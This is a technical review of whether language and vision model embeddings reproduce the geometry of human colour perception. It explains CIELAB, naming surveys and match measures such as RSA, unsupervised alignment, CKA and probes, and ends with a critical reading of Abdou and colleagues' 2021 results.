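# Whether language and vision models recover the geometry of human colour perception

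## Colour spaces, colour words and model representations

People with ordinary colour vision largely agree on which colours look alike. Orange looks closer to red than to blue, and purple looks like something between the two. These judgments are orderly enough that one can lay colours out as points, with similar colours close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A colour space is a system of this kind that gives each colour a position as a few numbers, from which one can compute the distance between any two colours.

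Artificial neural networks also assign positions to colours. A language model turns the word "red" into a long list of numbers, and an image model does the same with a picture of a red square. The distances between the lists for different colours define a layout, which researchers compare with the human one to find out how much of the structure of colour perception a system can learn from text, pictures, or both.

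### Three dimensions

Most people's retinas contain three classes of cone, the receptor cells used for colour vision. Their sensitivities peak at about 425, 530 and 560 nanometres, according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*. Light can contain any mixture of wavelengths, but the cones reduce it to three responses, so two physically different lights look the same if they produce the same three responses. The classic test of dimensionality therefore counts the primary lights an observer must mix to match every colour. *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness* explains that most observers need three, while dichromats, who lack the function of one cone class, need only two.

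Nerve cells behind the cones then recombine the three responses. *Plasticity in perception* (Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues, 2020) describes three resulting signals. The first adds the long- and medium-wave responses and carries brightness. The second subtracts one of those responses from the other and separates reddish from greenish light. The third compares the short-wave response with the other two and varies, very roughly, from blue to yellow. The brain transforms these signals further to produce the colours people report.

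Not everyone's colour vision has exactly three dimensions. Inherited red-green deficiencies affect about 6% of males. Many of those affected are anomalous trichromats, whose cones have shifted sensitivities. *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats* notes that their colour vision is still three-dimensional. Some women who carry the altered gene may have a fourth dimension, though Isherwood and colleagues call this hard to establish. "The human geometry of colour" is therefore shorthand for the geometry of an average observer with three working cone classes.

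### From similarity ratings to a map

Matching experiments show which lights look the same, but not how different two colours look, which people have to be asked to judge. In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman studied 14 colours, from violet at 434 nanometres to red at 674. His 31 participants rated the similarity of every pair from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical), according to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*. Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, use the averaged ratings, converted to dissimilarities between 0 and 1, to show how a table of judgments becomes a map.

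The method, multidimensional scaling, works as follows. Call the judged dissimilarity of colours i and j δ(i,j). Place the 14 colours as points on a plane, measure the distance d(i,j) between every two points, and add up the squared errors:

stress = Σ (δ(i,j) − d(i,j))², summed over all pairs.

A computer then shifts the points step by step until the total stops falling. No formula gives the best positions outright.

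The points from Ekman's data form a circle, although wavelength varies along a straight line. In the table, the dissimilarity between violet (434 nanometres) and the other colours rises to 0.98 at yellow (584 nanometres), then falls to 0.84 at the red end. The two ends of the spectrum bend towards each other because violet looks more like red than like yellow.

The ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, with 47 of the 91 pairs having a dissimilarity of 0.90 or more. Once two colours look altogether different, people distinguish little between further degrees of difference. Groenen and van de Velden found that a map fitted to the raw ratings made errors in opposite directions for small and large dissimilarities, and that the fit improved when the map had to preserve only the rank order of the pairs. It is therefore often safer to compare rank order.

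Rotating, shifting or flipping a map of this kind doesn't change the distances between its points. Only those distances carry information, so a map of human judgments can be compared with a neural network's internal representations even though their axes need not line up.

### CIELAB

Collecting ratings for every pair of a few hundred colours is laborious, and most of the model experiments use a ready-made space instead. The usual choice is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1976. Colour scientists already had three numbers for any light, the tristimulus values X, Y and Z, but equal distances in those coordinates (as ISO/CIE point out in their 2019 standard) do not correspond to equally perceptible differences. CIELAB bends the coordinates to bring the two closer together. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical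 Commission, gives the definition:

- L = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16
- a = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]
- b = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

Here Xn, Yn and Zn describe a reference white, and f is a cube root except for very small values, where it is a straight line. The L axis represents lightness. For the reference white, all three ratios equal 1, which gives L = 100 and a = b = 0. The a axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b axis from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Greys lie on the line where a and b are both zero. A colour's distance from that line corresponds roughly to how vivid it is, and its direction from the line corresponds to its hue.

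The colour difference, ΔE, is in its simplest form the straight-line distance between two colours, √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²). CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019) offers it as a measure of perceived difference. Electropedia describes CIELAB as "approximately uniform", since it departs from human judgment in places. Researchers can compare a model's layout with either CIELAB, which approximates human judgments with a formula, or Ekman's table, which records them directly.

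### Chips and colour words

A text-only model receives words but no visual input, so comparing its representations with human colour perception requires a table that links colour words to positions in a colour space. Naming surveys provide this table using Munsell chips, which are standard painted samples ordered by hue, lightness and saturation. The usual chart has 330 chips: 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, plus ten chips from white through grey to black.

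The chart became important because of a dispute about language. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic colour terms from eleven universal categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. A basic colour term is a common, general word such as "red", rather than "teal" or "seafoam". The eleven in English are black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. *Categorical colour geometry* adds that some researchers treat basicness as a matter of degree. Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had tested speakers of only 20 languages, sometimes one speaker per language, and that all the speakers were in the San Francisco Bay Area and also spoke English.

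*World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes how fieldworkers showed 330 colour chips one at a time to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, on average 24 per language, and asked them to name each one. The fieldworkers then showed the whole chart and asked for the best example of each basic colour term. To test the objection that investigators had read universal categories into the data, Kay and Regier created a thousand artificial surveys by rotating each language's naming pattern by a random angle around the hue circle. The centres of the named categories clustered more tightly in the real survey than in any of the artificial ones. Languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have (the Dani of New Guinea have two). *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories* reports that the languages in the original 20-language study also differed in where they drew category boundaries, but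 that the best examples varied much less. If words divide colours along lines that perception suggests, the use of those words is at least one way text could carry perceptual structure.

The standard source for English is Lindsey and Brown's *The color lexicon of American English* (2014). They asked 51 Americans to name the same 330 chips freely, using single words, and collected 122 terms. A cluster analysis reduced these to 20 categories, the eleven basic ones and nine others. In one common style of naming, speakers agreed closely on terms such as peach, teal, lavender and maroon.

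To turn this lexicon into a geometry of words, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, represented each colour word by its centroid, the average CIELAB coordinates of all the chips that people had given that name. They dropped words with fewer than 100 uses, which left 18. The procedure is sensible, but it loses a good deal of information, such as the fact that "green" covers a wider region than "yellow". The chips are also a limited sample. Jraissati and Douven (2018), in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, observe that naming studies have mostly used highly saturated colours, which leaves the duller interior of the space largely unexamined. Briscoe, in *Color Categorization and Categorical Perception*, cites estimates that people can tell apart some 2 million shades, so a test on 18 words or 330 chips examines only the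 coarse shape of colour space.

### Embeddings, layers and what a model has met

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Older word-embedding models give each word one fixed embedding. Newer language models recompute it at every layer using the surrounding words, so "red" has a different embedding at each layer and in each sentence, and an experimenter must choose which to use. Abdou and colleagues tried embedding the colour word on its own, averaging its embeddings over sentences from the web, and averaging them over fixed frames such as "the … is red". The frames were the same for every colour, so that differences in context would not be mistaken for differences in colour. Where a model split a word into pieces, they averaged the embeddings of the pieces.

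Text-only models are trained on text, many of them by predicting missing words or the next word. This training never shows them a colour, but the text includes what sighted people have written about colours, presumably even descriptions of the colour wheel.

A vision encoder turns an image into an embedding, so experimenters can show it the colour chips themselves. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, rendered all 330 chips as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and fed them to eleven encoders. These had been trained to assign images to labelled classes, match images with captions, reconstruct hidden parts of an image, or produce consistent outputs for different views of one image (self-distillation). The encoders trained on captions also learned from language, since captions contain colour words. Digital images store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, a format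 that engineers fitted to human cones, so the input has three dimensions of colour before any learning begins. It is an open question whether the encoder's embeddings preserve these dimensions, and what the distances between colours are in them.

Vision-language models learn from both images and text. In one common design, an image encoder and a text encoder are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The caption-trained encoders in Igali and Shamoi's comparison are the image encoders from models of this kind. In another design, a language model receives the image embedding as part of its input and generates text. The training data for both designs includes colour words alongside the colours they describe.

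### The question, and four grades of match

A model's colour geometry can be compared with that of human perception using two tables, one with the human distance between each pair of colours in a set and the other with the distance between the model's embeddings. Each table has 153 entries for 18 colour words, or 54,285 for 330 chips. If the entries in one table are approximately those in the other multiplied by a constant, the two arrangements of colours have approximately the same shape, apart from rotation, reflection and scale, even if one has three axes and the other a thousand.

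"The same shape" can mean more or less, and published claims of a match differ in how much they mean by it. Four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Clustering: similar colours lie near one another, red with orange and pink, say, and far from green.
2. Hue order: the hues follow one another around a circle as they do for people, from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.
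3. Distance correspondence: pairs that people find more different lie further apart in the model, across the whole table and within clusters as well as between them.
4. Identification: from the two tables alone, with all labels removed, one can work out which colour in the model is which colour for people.

A model can group similar colours together while reproducing little else of the geometry of colour perception. In both CIELAB and the language model BERT, Abdou and colleagues found purple, lavender, pink and orange among the nearest neighbours of violet, and aqua, olive, black and grey among the furthest. Groupings like these drove the higher correlations they measured, but the order of colours within the groups did not consistently agree. A test of hue order is demanding because it requires the right sequence, but it doesn't measure the spacing between hues and leaves out black, white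 and brown.

Identification depends on human colour space being lopsided, with some regions more crowded than others, and on the model reproducing that lopsidedness. If 14 hues were evenly spaced around a circle, one could rotate the circle to any of 14 positions, and flip it over, without changing any distance between hues. The distances would then fit 28 pairings equally well, so even a flawless model would not be enough to identify the right one.

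### Why colour became the test case

Few perceptual domains offer as much to measure a model against as colour. It has an international standard for computing differences and decades of human ratings, and three numbers are enough to specify a colour for most observers, so some errors in a model's arrangement of colours are easy to see. Colour words are also widespread, with names recorded in all 110 languages in the World Color Survey, but a language's names may not cover every colour. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that Hadza speakers, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, left many colour samples unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest.

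The last reason is that colour seems to be knowable only by sight. A blind person can learn a shape by touch, but cannot learn red through another sense. If a system without eyes arranges colours as people do, it must have learned the arrangement through language. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992) reports a similar experiment with people, in which participants ranked all pairs of nine hues by similarity. When they were given only the names, the rankings of everyone with any colour vision scaled into the familiar circle, but when colour-blind participants were shown the colours themselves, their circle collapsed along the red-green dimension. They therefore knew relations among the colour words that they could not see in the colours, presumably from hearing other people talk.

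The totally blind participants did less well, all falling outside the range of those with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. The gap looks smaller for associations between colours and adjectives. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) describes many people blind from birth who link red with hot and blue with cold much as sighted people do. But someone can know that red is associated with heat without knowing whether it is nearer to orange than to purple, and a comparison of colour geometries tests this second, relational kind of knowledge.

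## How a match between two colour geometries is measured

Every measure of a match reduces two colour layouts to one or two numbers, and so loses information. An invented example shows what can be lost. The reference space is a line with red at 0, orange at 1, blue at 10 and green at 12. A model uses the same four positions but swaps red and orange. It has separated the warm colours from the cool ones correctly and made one mistake among the warm ones.

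### Correlating the distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of colours in each space and correlates the two lists. Four colours make six pairs:

| Pair | Reference distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue–green | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| orange–blue | 9 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
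| red–blue | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| orange–green | 11 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| red–green | 12 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Most colour studies use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σg²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of pairs and g is the gap between a pair's two ranks. Of the six pairs here, four have a gap of 1 and two have a gap of 0, so Σg² = 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

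This high score comes almost entirely from the contrast between short distances within the clusters and long distances between them. A cruder model that put red and orange at one point, and blue and green at another, would still score 0.83. A high correlation is therefore good evidence of clustering, but it can occur even when the distances within clusters are wrong. Only a score close to 1 shows that the distances correspond throughout.

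The correlation also depends on which coefficient is used. The six distances in the example form 15 pairs. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs in which the same distance is longer in both spaces, minus the number in which the order is reversed, divided by 15. This gives (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Pearson's coefficient, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.98. Abdou and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient and other colour studies use Spearman's, so a reader can't compare their correlations directly.

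The standard significance tests for correlations assume independent entries, but distances are not independent. With four colours, moving red alone changes three of the six distances. A safer test shuffles the colours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure for any similarity score. The researcher randomly reassigns the items of one space K times, counts the number b of shuffles that score at least as high as the true assignment, and takes (b + 1)/(K + 1) as the p-value. Gröger, Wen and Brbić also warn that the best of many layers will score well by luck alone, a problem that applies to many studies of language models. A researcher who reports the best layer must therefore also pick the best layer in every shuffle.

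### Pairing colours without their names

RSA takes for granted that red in one space corresponds to red in the other. Unsupervised alignment drops this assumption and looks for the pairing of colours that makes the two sets of distances agree best. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, brought the method to a comparison of people and GPT models on 93 colours. It minimises a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

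GWD = min over Γ of Σ (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² Γ(i,k) Γ(j,l), summed over all i, j, k and l.

D(i,j) is the distance between colours i and j in one space, and D′(k,l) is the distance between colours k and l in the other. The transport plan Γ is a table of weights that add up to 1, in which Γ(i,k) is the strength of the pairing between colour i and colour k. The weights for each colour add up to the same total. If i is paired with k and j is paired with l, the formula adds a penalty when D(i,j) and D′(k,l) differ.

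In the four-colour example, pairing every colour with its namesake, each with a weight of 1/4, leaves four of the six distances off by 1. The sum counts each distance in both directions, so it equals 8 × 1² × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.5. Pairing the reference's red with the model's orange, and its orange with the model's red, makes every distance agree and reduces the sum to 0, so the method picks this pairing. The labels are used only afterwards, to compute the matching rate, which is the share of colours whose largest weight falls on themselves. Blue and green match themselves but red and orange do not, so the matching rate is 50%, while the same model's Spearman correlation is 0.89.

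With 93 colours a computer can't try every pairing, and the search can get stuck in solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. To make the search easier, Kawakita and colleagues subtracted a term εH(Γ) from the cost, where H is the entropy of the plan, a measure of how evenly it spreads its weights. They ran the search 500 times from random starting plans with different values of ε, and kept the plan with the lowest distance, calculated without the extra term. A random pairing would match 1 colour in 93 on average, or 1.08%. CIELAB correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 but matched only 4.3% of the colours.

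Work on images of objects shows the same divergence on a larger scale. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image models with human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. Networks trained on labelled images and networks trained to match different views of one image both correlated with the human judgments at about 0.4. But some of the label-trained networks matched around 10% of the objects, and the others matched no more than expected by chance.

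A high matching rate establishes identification, the most demanding grade of match. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a small change in the layout can change the rate sharply. If green sat at 11 instead of 12 in the example, the layout would be its own mirror image, and two pairings would have a distance of zero. One of them matches two colours correctly and the other matches none, so the result would depend on which pairing the search found. Takahashi and colleagues warn that the plan with the lowest distance may be partly due to luck. They also report the highest matching rate that any of the 500 runs reached. Choosing that run requires the labels, so they calculated the chance level in the same way, from the best of 500 random plans.

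The matching rate also gives no credit for near misses, so pairing red with orange scores the same as pairing red with green. For objects, Takahashi and colleagues added a category matching rate, which accepts any partner from the right category. The best encoders trained on captions scored about 50% on this measure, compared with about 20% for exact matches.

### Kernel alignment and its critics

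Kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, computed it between language models and CIELAB in four steps:

1. Turn each distance D into a similarity, exp(−D²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical colours and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.
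2. Centre each table by subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole table.
3. Divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging an embedding space does not change the value. A simpler variant, linear CKA, skips the first step and starts from the inner products of the embeddings.

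The bandwidth determines which distances affect the score. Loyola and colleagues set it to the median distance, which would be 9.5 in the four-colour example. Colours 1 unit apart then have a similarity of 0.99, colours 12 apart have 0.45, and CKA is 0.99 despite the swap. With a bandwidth of 1, all the similarities between warm and cool colours are practically zero. That leaves only the red–orange and blue–green pairs, whose distances are correct in the model, so CKA rises to 1 and again misses the swap. Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that the size of their scores depends on the bandwidth and that they tried only the median. Like RSA, CKA can support a claim of clustering and, near the top of its range, of corresponding distances, but it cannot establish identification.

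Researchers have also questioned whether CKA is reliable. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took embeddings from the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted their principal components, the independent directions along which embeddings vary, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger difference from the original embeddings than it shows between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. CKA thus mostly reflects a few directions of large variation. Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of embeddings onto the other and measures the remaining gap, reached the same threshold at about 85%.

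Davari and colleagues criticised CKA on different grounds, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises. Shifting a subset of the items changes the score, and one can raise or lower it at will without changing what the network does.

Loyola and colleagues reply that these studies compared networks with each other, whereas theirs compares a network with a fixed reference, so they "do not claim that their findings carry over directly". They use their scores only to compare layers, and also report Spearman correlations. The distinction is fair but only partly answers the problem, because the embeddings still vary and CKA gives most weight to their largest directions. If colour moves into smaller directions in later layers, CKA will fall even though a probe could still recover the colours. A drop between layers may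 therefore mean that the model has lost colour structure, or that larger differences of another kind now outweigh it.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* notes that ordinary CKA between two unrelated random sets approaches 1 when the embeddings have many more dimensions than there are items. Using a colour space as the fixed reference lowers this chance score, because a colour space has only three dimensions. For noise in very many dimensions, linear CKA with three equally spread coordinates is about √(3/n), where n is the number of colours. That is 0.16 for 122 colours and 0.03 for 4,000, so scores from data sets of different sizes are still not comparable. Loyola and colleagues used 122 Munsell chips and more than 4,000 English colour descriptions, and repeated the analysis on random samples of 122 descriptions. They also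 confirmed that CIELAB scores high against itself and that shuffled data score close to zero.

### What a linear probe can recover

RSA and CKA use a model's distances without reweighting its features. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), both scores change if a model duplicates a feature or stores it on a larger scale. If a model recorded lightness in a hundred numbers and hue in one, lightness would dominate its distances, even though both properties could be read from those numbers. A linear probe avoids this problem by learning how much weight to give each number.

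Let X be the table of embeddings, with one row per colour, and Y the table of CIELAB coordinates. The probe is a table of weights W that brings XW close to Y. Abdou and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁.

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, so a larger α tends to make the probe use fewer numbers. The probe was fitted on five sixths of the chips and tested on the remaining sixth, and this was repeated with a different sixth each time until every chip had been tested. The score is the share of the variance in the CIELAB coordinates that the predictions explain.

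Testing on separate colours is essential, because a probe with enough dimensions can fit any set of values. If three colours each have an embedding of two numbers and a randomly assigned lightness, some plane passes exactly through the three lightness values unless the embeddings lie on one line. The probe then reproduces the values perfectly, even though they are random. In general, a probe needs only n − 1 dimensions to fit n colours perfectly to arbitrary targets. Eighteen colour words need 17, and the large version of BERT has 1,024. A probe with fewer dimensions can still partly fit noise. With p dimensions of pure noise, an unpenalised probe explains on average p/(n − 1) of the variance in its own training colours, which is 30% for 100 dimensions and 330 chips.

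A control task measures how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that predict parts of speech. In their control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the embeddings.

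Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB coordinates among the colour chips ten times and averaged the results. They defined selectivity as the variance explained with the true coordinates minus the variance explained with the shuffled ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against random control tasks in general because the best solution to them is pure memorisation, which makes them trivial and unlike natural language.

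The colour version has the opposite weakness, because its control score should stay near zero whatever the probe does, so selectivity adds little to the ordinary test score. Hewitt and Liang's words recur in the test sentences, so memorising them raises the control score. Each chip occurs only once, so memorising random coordinates for the training chips doesn't help with the test chips. Shuffling also doesn't reveal whether the test chips resemble the training chips too closely, which is a real danger in the 2021 probe because it represented every chip as a blend of the same few colour words.

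A successful probe shows that weighted sums of an embedding's values can recover colour coordinates. It doesn't establish any of the four grades of match for the model's own distances, because the weights may stretch some directions and discard hundreds of others. A probe can also succeed despite small errors. In the four-colour example, a straight-line fit from the model's positions to the reference positions explains 98% of the variance, even with red and orange swapped.

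### Maps and second reference spaces

Classical scaling is a version of multidimensional scaling that computes the colours' positions directly, whereas the version that mapped Ekman's ratings searches for the best positions. Classical scaling squares the distances between colours, centres the table as in the second step of CKA, and multiplies it by −1/2. If the distances come from points in ordinary space, each entry is then the inner product of two colours' coordinates, measured from the centre of the map. The eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the colours' coordinates along the axes of the map.

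For the four reference colours, only one eigenvalue differs from zero, so one axis is enough. It places red at −5.75, orange at −4.75, blue at 4.25 and green at 6.25. These positions are the original line shifted so that its centre is at zero. Real tables rarely fit on one axis this exactly, and a two-dimensional map leaves out any variation along the remaining axes.

Maps make it easy to see clusters and check the order of hues, but two maps can look alike and still disagree in detail. In Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people arranged images of soaps, rocks and squishy toys by visual similarity and also described them in words. The averaged distances from the two tasks correlated at 0.74, and both maps showed the same three clusters. But unsupervised alignment showed that the two maps differed on individual images, especially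 those of materials that blended two categories.

A match with one reference space may also be a by-product of a match with another. CIELAB distances and human ratings resemble each other, so a model that resembles one will usually resemble the other to some degree. Partial correlation estimates what remains. Let r(m,h) be the correlation between the model's distances and the human ratings, r(m,c) that between the model and CIELAB, and r(h,c) that between the ratings and CIELAB. The partial correlation of model and ratings, with CIELAB held constant, is

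[r(m,h) − r(m,c) r(h,c)] / √[(1 − r(m,c)²)(1 − r(h,c)²)].

The partial correlation is the correlation between the model's distances and the human ratings after subtracting from each a straight-line prediction based on CIELAB. Using ranks instead of distances gives a partial rank correlation. As an example with invented numbers, if the model correlates with the ratings at 0.6 and with CIELAB at 0.7, and the ratings correlate with CIELAB at 0.8, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09. CIELAB would then account for nearly all of the model's agreement with the human ratings.

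A result like this means that the model resembles people in the respects CIELAB captures, not that it is unlike them. Partial correlation has no standard threshold for a good match, and it shares RSA's weakness within clusters. It also controls for the second space only as well as that space has been measured. If the control is a set of noisy human ratings, some of the structure they share with the model and CIELAB remains, and the model can seem to agree with CIELAB in ways that people don't.

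## Colour words in word embeddings and masked language models

For a model trained only on text to arrange colour words as human perception arranges colours, the text must contain that arrangement and training must be able to extract it. If a model fails, either condition may be unmet. Abdou and colleagues framed the question this way in 2021, when arguments about what a model could learn from text alone were mostly theoretical. Their study began the experimental work on colour.

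The three language models tested, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, date from 2018 to 2020 and are small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, which learn by filling in words hidden from a passage. ELECTRA learns by detecting which words in a passage another network has replaced.

### From colour words to two tables

The cutoff of 100 uses in Lindsey and Brown's naming data left 18 words: the eleven basic terms and seven others, including lavender, maroon, turquoise and violet. It excluded rarer answers such as "seafoam", "dew" and "puke".

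Abdou and colleagues embedded each colour word on its own, in sentences from the web, and in sentences built from templates. The templates combined three frames ("the skirt is red", "i have a red skirt" and "the red skirt is there") with 122 objects that plausibly come in many colours, drawn from 13 categories. This gave 366 sentences per colour word and 6,588 in total.

Two simpler kinds of representation served as baselines. One consists of co-occurrence counts, expressed as pointwise mutual information (PMI):

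PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

P(x, y) is the probability of finding words x and y near each other, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. Suppose "red" and "wine" each make up one word in 10,000. By chance, "wine" would directly follow "red" once in 100 million positions. If it does so 50 times as often, the PMI is log 50, or about 3.9. A colour word's embedding is the list of its PMI values with every word in the vocabulary. Abdou and colleagues took the counts from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and tried windows of one, two and three words. The other baseline was fastText, an older word-embedding model also trained on Common Crawl.

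For the distance test, they measured the similarity of two words in a model by the Pearson correlation between their embeddings. In CIELAB, they started from the colour difference between the two words' centroids, calculated with a formula called CMC, and converted it to a similarity:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × ΔE²).

Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, colours 50 apart have 0.08, and beyond that the value is almost zero. The conversion reflects the assumption, familiar from Ekman's ratings, that colours past a certain distance all look about equally different. But it doesn't affect the result, because Abdou and colleagues compared the two tables with Kendall's coefficient, which depends only on rank order, and the formula never changes the order of two distances. Whether black is further from yellow than blue is from red therefore counts as much as whether pink is closer to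 red than orange is. Some of the disagreement between models and CIELAB may come from comparisons on which people have no firm opinion.

### How much pretraining adds

The table below gives the scores reported by Abdou and colleagues. For the language models, it lists the correlation for the best layer, the average correlation over layers, and the probe's selectivity for the best layer.

| Representation | Correlation, best layer | Correlation, layer average | Probe selectivity, best layer |
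|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, web sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| BERT, templates | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, web sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, templates | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, web sentences | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, templates | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa, word alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
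| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Counts, window of 1 | 0.14 | – | 0.72 |
| Counts, window of 2 | 0.11 | – | 0.70 |
| Counts, window of 3 | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

A Kendall coefficient of 0.26 means that when two pairs of colours are compared, the same pair is closer together in both the model and CIELAB about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure is about 61.5% for fastText and between 55.5% and 58.5% for the counts.

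These correlations are weak but probably real. They were significant for the language models given the words in context, for fastText, and for the counts with a three-word window. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB centroids among the words, no significant correlation remained. The match is only in clustering, the loosest grade, because the order of colours within the clusters did not consistently agree with CIELAB.

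According to the paper's introduction, simple co-occurrence statistics capture part of the layout, but large-scale pretraining, as in BERT, encodes it "markedly better". The scores give this claim some support when BERT (0.26) is compared with the best of the co-occurrence counts (0.17), but very little when the pretrained models are compared with fastText. BERT leads fastText by 0.03, ELECTRA leads it by 0.02 with web sentences and has no lead with templates, and RoBERTa in context scores lower than fastText.

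BERT's small lead over fastText comes partly from the choice of layer. The language models could be scored on the best of many layers, while fastText had a single embedding per word. An average layer of BERT in context scored 0.19 or 0.20, which is below fastText. The significance tests don't show whether BERT's lead is real, because they compare each correlation with zero rather than with another model's correlation. They do give a sense of the noise, since BERT's 0.16 for the word alone was significant and the 0.14 for co-occurrence counts with a one-word window was not. If chance can produce correlations of about 0.1 with 18 words, a lead of 0.03 is poor evidence of a better layout.

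RoBERTa's score of 0.33 with the word alone is weak evidence for pretraining because it comes from a single layer. The model's layers averaged 0.02 in that condition, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and showed no consistent relation to CIELAB. Abdou and colleagues also observe that a language model has probably never encountered a colour word entirely on its own, and the embeddings they obtained this way agreed poorly with all the others.

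They also found that larger language models fitted CIELAB better than smaller ones, which suggests that bigger networks extract more of the layout from text. This has less bearing on the comparison with simpler methods, since the main experiments already used the large versions of all three models, and these did about as well as fastText.

### Fixed phrases and grammar

Some colour words fitted much better than others, and the ranking was largely the same across models and layers. Violet, orange and purple were among the best. Abdou and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people use the words.

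They found that colour words that occur more often in fixed combinations, as measured by PMI, fitted CIELAB less well. This makes sense for phrases such as "white wine" or "Green Party". The words around "white" in a text about wine have to do with grapes and bottles, so a model learns little from them about how white relates to other colours. Colour words that combine freely with many nouns presumably appear more often in descriptions of how things look.

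Grammar mattered too. A colour word can modify a noun, as in "the red car", but it can also be the subject of a sentence or fill some other role. Words that served more often as modifiers fitted better, and so did words whose uses were spread more evenly over different roles. Abdou and colleagues measured this spread by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(r) log p(r), summed over the roles r,

where p(r) is the share of the word's uses in role r. The two findings sit a little awkwardly together. A word that people used only as a modifier would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so at the extreme one measure predicts a good fit and the other a bad one.

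The paper says that usage accounts for the differences only "in part", and with 18 words, a few unusual ones could produce associations like these. Of the three associations, the one with fixed phrases seems the most useful, because it suggests why text might convey colour structure imperfectly however good the model is. It could also be tested without a new model, by removing the most common fixed phrases from the text, recomputing the counts, and checking whether the poorly fitting words improve.

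### What the probe scores measure

The probe results look far more impressive than the correlations, but most of the probe's performance comes from its design rather than from the language model. Selectivity for the best layers was between 0.74 and 0.78, which seems to mean that the embeddings account for about three quarters of the variation in the colours of the chips, but the baselines reached 0.70 to 0.72.

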